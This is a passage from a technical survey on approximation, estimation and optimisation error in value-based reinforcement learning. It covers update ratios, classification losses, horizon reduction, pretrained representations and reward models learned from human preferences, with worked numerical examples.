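Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28, so at the best allocation the data term is about 1.2 times the size term. Doubling N reduces the size term by 21%, and doubling D reduces the data term by 18%.

The size term has the same form as the theoretical rate for ReLU networks, but the data term is different. In the theory, estimation error grows with network size, roughly as N/D. The fitted data term does not contain N, so under the formula a larger network never does worse. This agrees with the chess results on 100,000 games or more, but not with those on 10,000. The formula was fitted to the range of network sizes and data sets in the experiment, and that range usually excludes cases of severe overfitting.

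E also includes the approximation error that results when every network in the experiment lacks the same information, as the chess networks lack the move history. A programmer who read E as pure noise would conclude that no improvement was possible, when a better input would help.

For value functions there are further difficulties. An agent that collects its own data changes the distribution as it improves, so D does not count samples from one fixed source. With bootstrapped targets, a low loss is weak evidence that the values are accurate. Studies of value-based agents therefore tend to measure how much data the agent needs to reach a given return. (Studies of reward models face different problems, because the labels come from people.)

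### More updates or a larger network

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied agents that store their transitions and train on them repeatedly. The updates-to-data ratio, u, is the number of gradient steps per new transition. With the network size fixed, they found that the data needed to reach a given return follows

D(u) ≈ D_min + (k/u)^c

where D_min, k and c are fitted constants. To see what this implies, suppose D_min is 100,000, k is 400,000 and c is 1.

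| Updates per transition | Transitions needed | Total updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| 8 | 150,000 | 1,200,000 |

Extra computation can replace some of the data, but with diminishing returns. The saving comes mostly from lower optimisation error, because the same network is trained more on each transition. D_min is the amount of data that extra training cannot replace. It includes the data needed for estimation and the data needed for exploration, though the decomposition does not cover exploration.

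More updates also make the network overfit, because it trains more often on the same transitions. Rybkin and colleagues countered this with smaller batches. The network can also lose plasticity, the ability to fit new targets later in training, and a lower learning rate reduced this loss. The formula therefore describes agents whose batch size and learning rate change with u. It predicted held-out results on simulated control benchmarks, including runs with larger budgets than those used to fit it, though the networks were small by the standards of other fields.

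Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, added network size, N:

D(u, N) ≈ D_min + (k/u)^c + (h/N)^e

They trained networks with 256 to 4,096 nodes per layer on simulated robot tasks. For combinations of u and N outside the fitted range, the formula was off by 18% on average. Increasing only the number of updates took 26% more data on average than their recommended balance, and increasing only the size of the network took 11% more. The formula looks like the scaling law for supervised learning, but the terms it adds up are amounts of data, not components of the error.

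A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, which should reduce optimisation error. In the small networks, larger batches did reduce the error on the training transitions, but the error on held-out transitions stopped falling or rose. Fu and colleagues call this effect TD-overfitting. Larger networks helped because they showed it only at much larger batch sizes. The effect differs from ordinary overfitting because the larger networks had lower errors on both the training and held-out transitions.

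To help find the cause, a second network, a passive critic, was trained to match the main network's targets without influencing them. When the main network was small, even a large passive critic had a high error on held-out transitions, but when the main network was large, even a small passive critic matched the targets quite well. The main problem was therefore the quality of the targets.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a small network cannot represent the values of different states separately, so fitting one transition disturbs the estimates for others. Those estimates then become targets. If so, larger networks help by reducing the approximation error that bootstrapping feeds back into training. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment measured the distance to bootstrapped targets, not to the true values.

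The best batch size differed about 40-fold between the smallest and largest networks at eight updates per transition. However, a batch two to four times larger or smaller than the best size required only 18 to 26% more data.

### Classification losses

Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, report several cases in which performance with squared error levelled off or fell as the value network grew. They replaced squared error with a classification loss.

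Their preferred version, HL-Gauss, divides the range of possible values into bins. The network outputs a probability for each bin, and the value estimate is the average of the bin centres weighted by these probabilities. HL-Gauss turns each numerical target into a bell curve over the bins. With bins of width 1, a target at the centre of a bin and the usual amount of smoothing, that bin gets a probability of about 0.50, its two neighbours get 0.23 each and the next two get 0.02 each. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match these target probabilities.

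With unlimited data and a rich enough network, the new loss leads to the same value function as squared error. If a state's targets vary, the best prediction is the average of their bell curves, whose mean equals the mean target apart from small rounding and edge effects. But large errors affect the gradients of the two losses differently. For squared error, the gradient with respect to the prediction is proportional to the error, so a target that is off by 100 produces a gradient 100 times as large as one that is off by 1. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to each of the network's raw outputs is the difference between two probabilities, so its size never exceeds 1.

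On Atari video games, agents trained with HL-Gauss outperformed those trained with squared error, both when they collected their own data and when they learned from fixed data sets. When one network learned 40 games from recorded play, performance with squared error stopped improving beyond 34 layers, while performance with HL-Gauss kept improving up to 101 layers and 80 million parameters. On simulated robot manipulation, the best performance with HL-Gauss was 67% higher than with squared error.

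The control experiments make it possible to say which error fell:

- Approximation error is an unlikely explanation. Farebrother and colleagues trained a network with the same bins and probabilities on squared error. It can represent the same value functions, but it did no better than an ordinary network.
- Estimation error explains part of the gain. HL-Gauss lost less performance when the researchers added noise to the rewards. Atari experiments usually repeat the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time, and without this randomness the two losses performed about equally.
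- Optimisation error explains another part. Most of the advantage disappeared when the agents estimated the value of the fixed policy that had collected the data, instead of a policy that kept changing. In a separate test on images, networks trained with cross-entropy were better at fitting targets that grew over time.

These explanations overlap, because randomness in the game also makes the targets change more during training. The chess experiments, where the targets are fixed and contain little noise, are consistent with them. HL-Gauss solved 82.0% of puzzles and chose the engine's best move 61.8% of the time, compared with 80.8% and 58.9% for squared error.

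Classification does not always do better than squared error. A simpler version called two-hot, which splits each target between the two nearest bins, did worse on Atari when agents collected their own data. Smoothing across neighbouring bins seems to matter, probably because it reduces overfitting and trains the network to treat nearby values as similar.

### Shorter horizons

A better loss does not stop errors from building up over many bootstrapped steps. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data and larger networks alone can overcome this. They generated up to a billion transitions, about 1,000 times the usual amount for learning from a fixed data set, for each of four difficult simulated robot tasks, including moving several cubes and walking through a large maze. They also removed other difficulties by giving the agent exact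 state measurements instead of images and choosing goals that the data covered.

None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and performance often levelled off well before a billion transitions. All four failed completely on the hardest cube task. Enlarging the network to 591 million parameters, about 35 times the original size, helped on some tasks but was not enough to master them. Estimation error should have been small with so much data, and a lack of capacity did not explain the failures either. The same methods solved versions of the tasks with fewer objects, using data from the same source.

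Park and colleagues then built a simpler problem to isolate the cause, a combination lock with H states in a row. In each state, the correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. They compared deep Q-learning with one-step and 64-step targets. The optimal value function is the same in both cases, so both need the same capacity.

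The two versions had similar errors relative to their own training targets, but the one-step version had much larger errors relative to the true values. Its errors grew with distance from the end. A larger network, a lower learning rate and slower target updates gave little or no improvement.

The likely mechanism is that errors add up as information passes from one fit to the next. Suppose each fit leaves an error of 0.1 in the same direction and there is no discounting. With one-step targets and 4,096 states, information from the end passes through about 4,096 fits, and the error at the start is about 410. With 64-step targets, it passes through 64 fits, and the error is 6.4. In both cases each estimate is within 0.1 of its target, so the training loss does not show the accumulated error.

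Longer targets reduce the number of times the 0.1 error is added, whether it comes from approximation, estimation or optimisation, so the gain from them cannot be attributed to any one of the three. In the lock, incomplete optimisation is the most likely source of the error, because the data cover every state, the transitions are deterministic, and larger networks did not help much.

Adding multi-step targets to one of the standard methods, with the same network, also raised its performance on many of the robot tasks and let it benefit from more data. For some tasks that also needed a simpler policy, Park and colleagues used one policy to choose an intermediate goal and another to choose the actions to reach it. This split reduces the policy's approximation error and can help even if the value function is exact. Their method SHARSA combines both changes. It proposes intermediate goals by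 imitating the data, picks the one with the highest value, and learns those values from multi-step targets. Only SHARSA and a variant that also uses values to choose the low-level actions made real progress on all four tasks, though SHARSA did not master them all.

Multi-step targets introduce their own error when the recorded behaviour is poor. If the recorded agent makes a mistake three steps after a good action, the mistake lowers the target for the good action. SHARSA therefore assumes that short stretches of the data are close to optimal.

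*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon can also discard information that no algorithm could recover. Suppose picking up a key takes one extra step, and 50 steps later the key opens a door to a large reward. A learner that judges 20-step segments only by the rewards inside them will count the extra step against picking up the key but never credit it with the later reward, however many segments it has. Adding a value estimate at the end of each segment can restore the missing information, but only if the state records whether the agent has the key. The estimate also brings back the dependence on bootstrapping that the shorter horizon was meant to reduce.

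## How pretraining and learned representations change the trade

Most of the weights in a value network compute features of the state, and only the last layer turns those features into a value. Such a network has the form

V̂(s) = φ(s)ᵀw

where φ(s) is a vector of k features and w holds k weights. The map φ is the representation. Pretraining finds φ from other data, such as recordings of other tasks, videos or text. The returns for the task at hand then only have to determine w, so their noise adds about σ²k/n to the error, however many weights it takes to compute φ.

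Freezing pretrained features limits the learner to functions that are linear in those features. This lowers estimation error but adds some approximation error, which is a good trade when the learner has few returns to train on.

### What the other data pay for

Let Φ be the class of representations that pretraining can choose from, φ̂ the one it finds, and φ* the one in Φ that suits the new value function best. Write f_φ for the best linear predictor on the features φ, and f_n for the predictor that the learner fits to n returns using φ̂. The excess risk is

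R(f_n) − R(V) = [R(f_n) − R(f_φ̂)] + [R(f_φ̂) − R(f_φ*)] + [R(f_φ*) − R(V)]

The bracket containing f_n is the estimation error, about σ²k/n. The bracket containing V is the approximation error of the whole class, which only a richer Φ or more features can reduce. The middle bracket is the error from imperfect pretraining. It comes from the finite pretraining sample, not the sample of returns, so for the new task it behaves like approximation error as long as φ̂ stays fixed.

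Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, bound the first two brackets for ordinary regression. Pretraining has J tasks with N examples each, and fits one shared representation and J separate weight vectors to all of them by least squares. If Φ contains a representation that is exactly right for every task, the error on a new task is at most of order

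σ² [ C(Φ)/(JN) + k/n ]

up to logarithmic factors, where C(Φ) measures the capacity of Φ. If φ is itself linear in d raw inputs, it is a matrix of d × k weights and C(Φ) is dk. Without pretraining, the error would be of order σ²d/n.

*The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) compares the learned predictors with the best ones in the class, without assuming that Φ contains the right representation. Adding the approximation error of the class gives a bound on the total error. Averaged over the pretraining tasks themselves, the excess error over the best in class is typically of order √(C(Φ)/(JN)) + 1/√N. The first term comes from learning the representation and vanishes as the number of tasks J grows, even if N stays small. The second comes from learning a separate predictor for each task, and more tasks do not reduce it.

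The result is weaker for a new task drawn at random from the same distribution as the pretraining tasks. The error from learning the representation then shrinks only as 1/√J, where J is the number of pretraining tasks, and in the worst case more examples per task cannot improve this rate. Suppose one task in a hundred depends on a certain feature. With 50 pretraining tasks, there is a 60% chance that none of them involves the feature, and in that case even a million examples from each would not reveal it.

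### Task diversity

Du and colleagues get all JN examples to count by assuming that the pretraining tasks cover the features a new task may need. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, state this condition for general losses and predictors. Take any alternative representation h′ and refit the best predictor on it for each task. Let avg(h′) be the extra loss compared with the true representation, averaged over the pretraining tasks, and let worst(h′) be the extra loss on the hardest new task under consideration. The pretraining tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every h′,

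worst(h′) ≤ avg(h′)/ν + ε

Pretraining can only make avg(h′) small, and the condition turns this into a guarantee for new tasks. The resulting bound on the excess risk is of order

(1/ν) √( (C(Φ) + J·C(F₀))/(JN) ) + √( C(F₀)/n ) + ε

where C(F₀) is the capacity of the class of task-specific predictors.

For example, let the true representation have two uncorrelated features, each with a mean square of 1. Of 100 pretraining tasks, 98 depend only on feature 1 and two only on feature 2, each with a weight of 1 on its feature. A representation that drops feature 2 has an average extra loss of 0.02, which could easily go undetected in pretraining on noisy data. On a new task that depends on feature 2, the extra loss is 1, so ν is at most 0.02 and the representation term in the bound is at least 50 times as large as avg(h′). If half of the tasks depended on each feature, the ratio would be 2. If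 none depended on feature 2, ν would be zero and the bound would give no guarantee.

It is easy to violate this condition without noticing when learning value functions. If every pretraining task rewards a robot for reaching some location, the features may track position accurately but omit the battery level. They would fail on a task that penalises energy use, even in the same environment.

Both the tasks and the inputs used in pretraining have to match the new problem. For linear representations, Du and colleagues require the pretraining inputs to vary at least c times as much as the new task's inputs in every direction, and the representation term in their bound grows as 1/c. The constant c plays a similar role to the concentrability coefficient. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all tasks have the same input distribution. This rarely holds for value functions, because different rewards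 lead to different policies, which visit different states.

### When frozen features beat raw features

Suppose the returns have a noise variance of 25, and 1,000 raw features represent the value function exactly. Pretraining has produced ten features, and the best linear function of them has a squared error of 0.5. According to the formula σ²dk/(JN), and ignoring constants, this error corresponds to 500,000 pretraining examples, for instance 10,000 from each of 50 tasks. To leading order, the total errors after n returns are

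- raw features: 25 × 1,000/n
- pretrained features: 0.5 + 25 × 10/n

At n = 5,000 returns, the totals are 5 and 0.55. They are equal when 24,750/n = 0.5, which gives n = 49,500. With more returns than that, the raw features have the lower total. If the states are random, the raw total at 5,000 returns is 6.25 instead of 5, and the two totals are equal at about 50,500 returns.

Pretraining does not necessarily reduce the total amount of data. Reaching an error of 0.55 with the raw features would take about 45,500 returns, so the pretrained features save about 40,500 returns on this task but require 500,000 examples from elsewhere. If every example counts equally, pretraining breaks even only after about 13 such tasks. In practice, the examples are seldom equally easy to obtain. Existing recordings take almost no effort to collect, while each new return may require running a robot for several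 minutes.

### Frozen features, fine-tuning and training from scratch

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and updates all of them using the value data. The function class is as large as when training from scratch, so the approximation error is equally low. The estimation error depends on how far training moves the weights.

The example can be extended to show this. Arrange the 1,000 raw features into uncorrelated directions with a mean square of 1, so that ten of them are the pretrained features. Fit the weights on those ten freely, and put a ridge penalty of strength β on the other 990, which contain the missing 0.5. By the earlier formula for ridge regression, the total error is

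25 × 10/n + (a + 0.5β²)/(1 + β)², where a = 25 × 990/n

With β = 0 this is training from scratch on the raw features, and as β grows it approaches the frozen features. The best β is 2a.

| Returns | From scratch | Frozen | Fine-tuned with the best β | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5.00 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 9.9 |
| 20,000 | 1.25 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 2.5 |
| 49,500 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| 200,000 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

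Well-tuned fine-tuning is never worse than the other two, since both are special cases of it. The gain over frozen features is small when returns are scarce, and the risk is larger. At 5,000 returns, a β of 0.25 would give an error of 3.2, about six times that of the frozen features. Neural networks are often trained without an explicit penalty, and the learning rate and the number of training steps limit how far the weights move.

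A good starting point does not protect against noise if training continues until the network fits every return. With 500 returns and 1,000 features, gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest to the initial weights. The formula for the second descent then applies, with ‖w‖² replaced by the squared distance between the initial and the true weights. If pretraining reduces this squared distance from 100 to 0.5, the expected error falls from 75 to 25.3, and nearly all of the remaining error comes from fitting noise. The frozen features would have an error of 1.0 with the same 500 returns.

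Pretraining can also help without reducing the number of features. Du and colleagues analyse representations that only rescale the raw features. Suppose pretraining multiplies feature i by b_i, and the learner then limits the length of the weight vector. A feature with a large b_i needs only a small weight to affect the prediction, while a feature with a small b_i can still be used but needs a larger weight. The limit therefore again acts as a penalty that varies between directions, with its strengths set by the other tasks. The theorems of Du and colleagues and of Tripuraneni and colleagues apply when the representation stays fixed on the new task, and Tripuraneni and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work.

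### Shared features with bootstrapped targets

When the targets are bootstrapped, the shared features must fit a new set of targets in every round. *Learning Shared Representations in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Borsa, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2016) extended fitted Q-iteration to several tasks whose value functions share features. *Sharing Knowledge in Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (D'Eramo, Tateo and colleagues, 2024) then combined the bound of Maurer and colleagues with the analysis of value iteration. In the resulting bound, the error of each round, averaged over the tasks, replaces the single-task error and is still multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ)².

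In this bound, adding tasks reduces the error term for learning the shared layers, but more tasks may also require more shared features, which increases the error term for fitting each task's own predictor. D'Eramo and colleagues argue that for a moderate number of tasks, the features that suffice for one task are usually enough.

Kausthubh and Bharadwaj (2025), in *Generalisation in Multi-Task Offline Q-Learning*, study the same method on fixed data sets and give an error rate of 1/√(JN) for J tasks with N transitions each. This rate is too optimistic for the whole error. With |Φ| possible representations and |Ψ| possible predictors for each task, the logarithm of the number of combinations is log|Φ| + J log|Ψ|. Dividing by JN gives log|Φ|/(JN) + log|Ψ|/N, so adding tasks shrinks only the first term, which comes from choosing the representation. For a new task with frozen features, their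 bound has one term for the capacity of the predictor class and another for the error of the features. Both are multiplied by the concentrability coefficient and by a power of the horizon, so poor coverage makes imperfect features more harmful. In small synthetic problems built to satisfy the assumptions, the error fell as they added tasks.

Features that represent V well may still be unsuitable for bootstrapping, which also requires them to represent the Bellman updates. One kind of environment guarantees this. In a low-rank environment, the transition probabilities have the form

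P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀμ(s′)

The expected value of any function g at the next state is then linear in φ(s, a), because it equals φ(s, a)ᵀ Σ μ(s′)g(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′. If the expected rewards are also linear in φ, the Bellman update of every function is linear in φ, so the linear class is Bellman complete. A representation that captures the transitions therefore works for every reward function that is linear in its features.

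Known guarantees are weaker when an agent must learn such features while acting than when it starts with them. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must also satisfy a constraint, such as a safety limit. In each round, the agent searches for features that can linearly predict the expected next value of every function in a large test class, then fits its value functions on those features. Over K rounds, the total reward lost relative to the best permitted policy grows at most as K^(3/4), compared with K^(1/2) for an earlier method that knows the features in advance. Halving the bound on average loss per round therefore takes 16 times as many rounds instead of four. Both rates are upper bounds, and nobody has shown that the gap is necessary. The theorem also assumes that the exact features are among the candidates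 the agent searches. Even then, as the earlier lower bounds show, good features cannot make up for data that miss the relevant states.

### Which features suit value functions

Two sets of k features with the same approximation error can need very different amounts of data. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference with a quantity they call the effective dimension. Let there be S states, let P be the projection onto the functions that are linear in the features, and let e_i be the function that is 1 at state i and 0 elsewhere. Then

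d_eff = S · max over i of ‖P e_i‖²

When the learner has one label per state, ‖P e_i‖² measures how much the fit at state i depends on that state's own label. The S values add up to k, so the largest is at least k/S, and none exceeds 1. The effective dimension therefore lies between k and S.

With 400 states and a single feature, there is only one weight to fit, but d_eff depends on the feature. If the feature has the same nonzero value at every state, a return from any state helps to determine the weight, and d_eff is 1. If it is nonzero at only one state, only returns from that state help, and d_eff is 400.

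For states sampled uniformly and observed returns as labels, Le Lan and colleagues bound the excess risk by a quantity of order

A + (d_eff/n) A + σ²k/n

plus a smaller term, where A is the approximation error. The noise term depends on k and not on d_eff. A high effective dimension instead makes the misfit at the sampled states a poor guide to the rest. The bound also holds only once n reaches 8 d_eff log(6k/δ). With ten features and δ = 0.05, this is about 570 returns if d_eff is 10, and about 22,700 if it is 400.

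### Features from future visits

A natural source of features is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. It describes a state by the expected discounted number of future visits to every state under a given policy. If Ψ(s, s′) is that number and r(s′) is the expected reward at s′, then

V(s) = Σ Ψ(s, s′) r(s′)

where the sum runs over s′. The visits do not depend on the rewards, so an agent can learn Ψ without any reward data and then combine it with whatever rewards a new task has. Successor features apply the same idea to features, replacing the visit counts with the expected discounted sum of future feature vectors. If the reward is linear in the original features, the value is linear in the successor features, with the same weights. In both cases a new reward function needs no new features as long as the policy stays the same. A better policy visits different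 states, and then the old features may no longer fit.

Ψ has as many columns as there are states, so it has to be compressed, usually to the k left singular vectors with the largest singular values, because the largest singular value left out limits the approximation error. If the transition matrix is symmetric, the singular values lie between 1/(1 + γ) and 1/(1 − γ), or between 0.5 and 100 at γ = 0.99. On a ring of 400 states where the agent steps left or right at random, the largest is 100, the 21st is 45, the 101st is 3.3 and the last is 0.5. A hundred features therefore capture the components of V that can become large. These vectors are waves that spread evenly around the ring, so the effective dimension equals k, its minimum.

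Other environments are less favourable. Le Lan and colleagues compared several layouts of 400 states, each with randomly generated rewards, and fitted values to 300 sampled returns. A square grid and a torus (a grid whose opposite edges connect) have almost the same singular values, but the torus had a much lower effective dimension at large k and a clearly lower error. When every state led to every other, one feature was best, because all states have nearly the same future and additional features mostly fit noise.

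In a standard maze of four connected rooms, the singular vectors generalised well but had a higher approximation error than features that depend on the rewards. Random features had a very high approximation error. Features that do not depend on rewards can serve more tasks, but each task may need more of them.

Le Lan and colleagues also measured the effective dimension of the last hidden layer in five deep Q-learning agents on 60 Atari games. Agents with a lower effective dimension generally scored higher. To test whether this was more than a correlation, they added a penalty on the length of the feature vectors to one agent and trained it on 5% of the recorded play from 17 games. The penalty lowered the effective dimension during the first 80 training iterations and raised the returns. It also stopped the features from collapsing into fewer independent directions, a collapse that would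 have raised the approximation error, so the experiment does not show which error fell.

### Random rewards as pretraining tasks

The singular vectors are impractical to compute when the states are video game images, but a network can approximate them by learning many value functions at once. Suppose a matrix Ψ holds the true values, with one row per state and one column per pretraining task. Minimising ‖ΦW − Ψ‖² over k features Φ and weights W gives features that span the top k left singular vectors of Ψ. Training a network to predict the values of many reward functions therefore pushes it towards the features that those value functions share.

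Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Proto-Value Networks*, apply this to Atari games. Networks with random weights divide the game's images into sets, and each set defines a task whose reward is 1 whenever the image belongs to it. The main network uses recorded play to learn the values of these tasks under a policy that acts at random. In a small environment with symmetric transitions, this procedure would produce proto-value functions as features. On several games, a linear value function on the learned features needed only about four million interactions with the game's real reward to do about as well as a standard deep Q-network.

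The smallest networks produced their best features with ten tasks or fewer, and the largest with 50 to 100, so more tasks were not always better. The trade-off D'Eramo and colleagues describe may be part of the reason, since a network of fixed size has to fit all the tasks with the same features. Farebrother and colleagues suggest that a single task may also produce much richer features than the linear theory predicts.

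### Pretraining on forty games

The largest of these experiments pretrained on real rewards. In *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) trained one network with up to 80 million parameters on recorded play from 40 Atari games. The network had shared layers and a separate output layer for each game, and it learned with Conservative Q-Learning, the pessimistic algorithm mentioned earlier. Trained on 400 million transitions from mediocre players, who scored 51% of the human level, the network reached 78%, while a larger model that learned by imitation reached 31%.

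Kumar and colleagues then transferred the layers that process images to five games outside the original 40 and trained new layers on top. Each game had 1% of the usual data, or about 500,000 transitions. The pretrained network scored 45% higher on average than the same network trained from random weights. Lower approximation error probably doesn't explain the gain, because the network trained from scratch can represent everything the pretrained one can. The gain more plausibly came from lower estimation error, lower optimisation error or both. Most of the main experiments used a single training seed because they required so much computation.

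The pretrained network also adapted quickly to modified versions of three games from its pretraining, such as Breakout with hidden bricks. After three million frames of new play, it did better than both the same network trained from scratch and a standard deep Q-network trained on 50 million frames.

Pretraining failed in several other cases:

- When the agent had to collect its own data in an entirely new game, Space Invaders, none of the pretrained representations worked well. Space Invaders had also been one of the five games in the test with recorded data. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the features did not help the agent to explore, which recorded data make unnecessary.
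- Features from a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of images, did poorly even though they came from Atari images. Good features for reconstructing an image can omit a small object that decides the game, such as a ball. The comparison is not clean, because the autoencoder was a different kind of network and its features stayed frozen.
- Earlier multi-game agents, mostly ones that collected their own data, had often shown negative transfer, meaning that training on other games made them worse.

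Sharing a network also has a drawback during pretraining itself. The median score over the 40 games was 59.5% of the human level with squared error and 98.9% with a classification loss. Kumar and colleagues think that games with large values dominate the gradients of the shared layers when the loss is squared error. If so, an unsuitable loss can cancel the benefit of pooling data even when the games share useful features.

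### Video and language

Video usually comes without rewards or actions, but it records the order of frames. A learner can treat any later frame as a goal, assign a reward of −1 to each step before it, and fit a value function to the number of steps remaining. Ignoring discounting, a frame 30 steps before the goal then has a value of −30. In 2022, Ma and colleagues used a related objective to train VIP, an image representation, on first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. They kept its features frozen while robots learned to manipulate objects.

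Videos of people contain a very large number of tasks, since every frame can serve as a goal. But human hands and robot grippers look and move differently, so the videos may vary little along some directions in which the robot's images vary. The number of steps to a goal also reflects how the people in the videos behaved, and a robot may need a different route to the same goal.

Developers can also start from a model that already relates images to text. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a robot system whose value function starts from a pretrained vision-language model. The value function is trained on recorded robot runs to predict how many steps remain until the robot completes its instruction. The pretrained model supplies features for objects and words, but the value function has to learn from the robot data how far along a task is. Pretraining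 on text does not guarantee accurate values, and the inaccurate critics of reasoning models are an example.

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested frozen representations in a simpler setting, where the value of an action is its expected immediate reward. The agent had 50 actions with text descriptions, and the rewards were noisy versions of human moral judgments of those actions. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose from ten randomly selected actions. It knew the actions only through a fixed table of how similar each pair was, taken from either people or a language model. Agents whose table agreed more closely with human similarity judgments learned faster, chose fewer actions that people considered bad, and predicted the values of unseen actions better. Wynn and colleagues found the same pattern for ten aspects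 of human values, including honesty and fairness.

These differences can arise without approximation error. If no action's entry in the table is an exact combination of the others, the agent can represent any assignment of values to the 50 actions. The table still affects how much the agent learns about other actions from one reward. If stealing sweets is close to other kinds of theft in the table, a single penalty lowers the estimates for all of them. If they are far apart, the agent has to try each one.

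## Reward models learned from human preferences

The value functions discussed so far have mostly predicted rewards that a program can compute, such as the result of a game. Nobody can write such a program for a task like giving helpful advice. Developers instead ask people to compare outcomes, and they use these comparisons to train a reward model to score outcomes as people would. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains a language model to earn high scores.

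A reward model scores an outcome, while a value function predicts rewards that are still to come. In RLHF, the reward model scores the finished answer, and the critic predicts that score from the part written so far. The names do not always follow this distinction. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes outcome reward models, which predict after every token whether the final answer will be correct, so they are value functions for the policy that generated the training answers. Process reward models instead assess whether each step of an argument is correct, and a correct step may not lead to a correct final answer.

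Reward models also have approximation error and estimation error, because the learner chooses a function from a class using a finite sample. If a whole answer counts as one action and the episode ends there, the action's value equals its reward. The training labels contain no bootstrapped estimates, but they are comparisons between answers instead of numbers.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, it assumes that

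P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

where r is the reward. An answer that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each recorded choice:

log(1 + e^(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)))

The network is usually a pretrained language model with an added linear layer that outputs one number for the whole answer.

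As with noisy returns, even the true reward function has a positive loss. If the true rewards of the two answers in every pair differ by one point, the lowest possible average loss is 0.58.

When nearly everyone prefers the same answer, their comparisons give a poor estimate of how much better it is. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers. If the true difference in score is one point, the fitted difference has a standard error of about 0.23. If the true difference is five points, there is about a 50% chance that all 100 people prefer the same answer. When they do, the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart, so no finite difference minimises it. This kind of overfitting is a reason to stop training early, and Lambert notes that developers most often train for a single pass through the data.

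### One score for people who disagree

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 51% of people prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B. If a reward model must give each answer the same score for everyone, the best fit puts A's score above B's by log(0.51/0.49), or 0.04, almost as if everyone were indifferent. A policy that follows these scores gives 49% of people the answer they like less, however many comparisons the developers collect. A reward model whose scores also depended on who was asking could satisfy everyone. The error from using the same scores for everyone is therefore approximation error, of the same kind as the robot's at the identical doors.

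The Bradley–Terry formula can also fail for a group whose members disagree, even if it holds for each person. Suppose half of the people score three answers 0, 2 and 4, and the other half score all three 0. Across the whole group, the second answer beats the first 69% of the time, and the third beats the second equally often. Under the formula, any single set of scores that matches these two rates implies that the third beats the first 83% of the time, but the true rate is 74%.

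Barreto and colleagues give each person h a separate weight vector on shared features:

r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y)ᵀw_h

Training learns φ from many raters. For a new user, it keeps φ fixed and fits only w_h, which takes few comparisons.

How much data does this need? Let m raters each judge n pairs, and scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. For one reward model chosen in advance, the training loss differs from the true loss by at most

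(1/(3m)) · [ g + √( g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between) ) ], with g = log(2/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. V_within is the variance of the loss over one person's comparisons, averaged over people. V_between is the variance of the average loss from person to person. The table shows the bound for V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Bound |
|---|---|---|
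| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

With 100 raters, even unlimited comparisons barely help, because 100 people are still a small sample of the population. A set of 1,000 comparisons helps much more when it comes from 1,000 people than from 100. Pretraining on a few tasks is similarly limited, however much data each task provides. Barreto and colleagues say the bound is on "approximation error", but the bounded quantity goes to zero as the number of raters grows, so it is estimation error.

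For a whole class, g also includes the logarithm of the covering number, so the bound is usually higher for a class that distinguishes between users, and this larger class helps only if users disagree.

Barreto and colleagues tested this with artificial raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. They trained on about 61,000 comparisons and then adapted the model to 500 new users, using ten comparisons from each. The feature model predicted about 70% of the new users' preferences correctly.

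They also took an ordinary reward model, trained without telling raters apart, and refitted its last layer for each user. This did no better than leaving the model unchanged, which suggests that its features didn't capture what the users disagreed about. If as many people like long answers as dislike them, length has no effect on the average preference, so representing it doesn't help the network predict preferences during training.

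Another test used existing reward models in place of raters, and the feature model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. Neither test used individual people, so the gain for real users could be larger or smaller.

Disagreement also requires more data when the class can represent everyone's values. Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They represent each value, such as caution about risk, by two clusters of statements, one for it and one against. The clusters for different values lie in perpendicular directions in the network's internal representation. With k values and q examples per cluster, the share of new comparisons that the model gets wrong is at most

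2kq²e^(−q/45)

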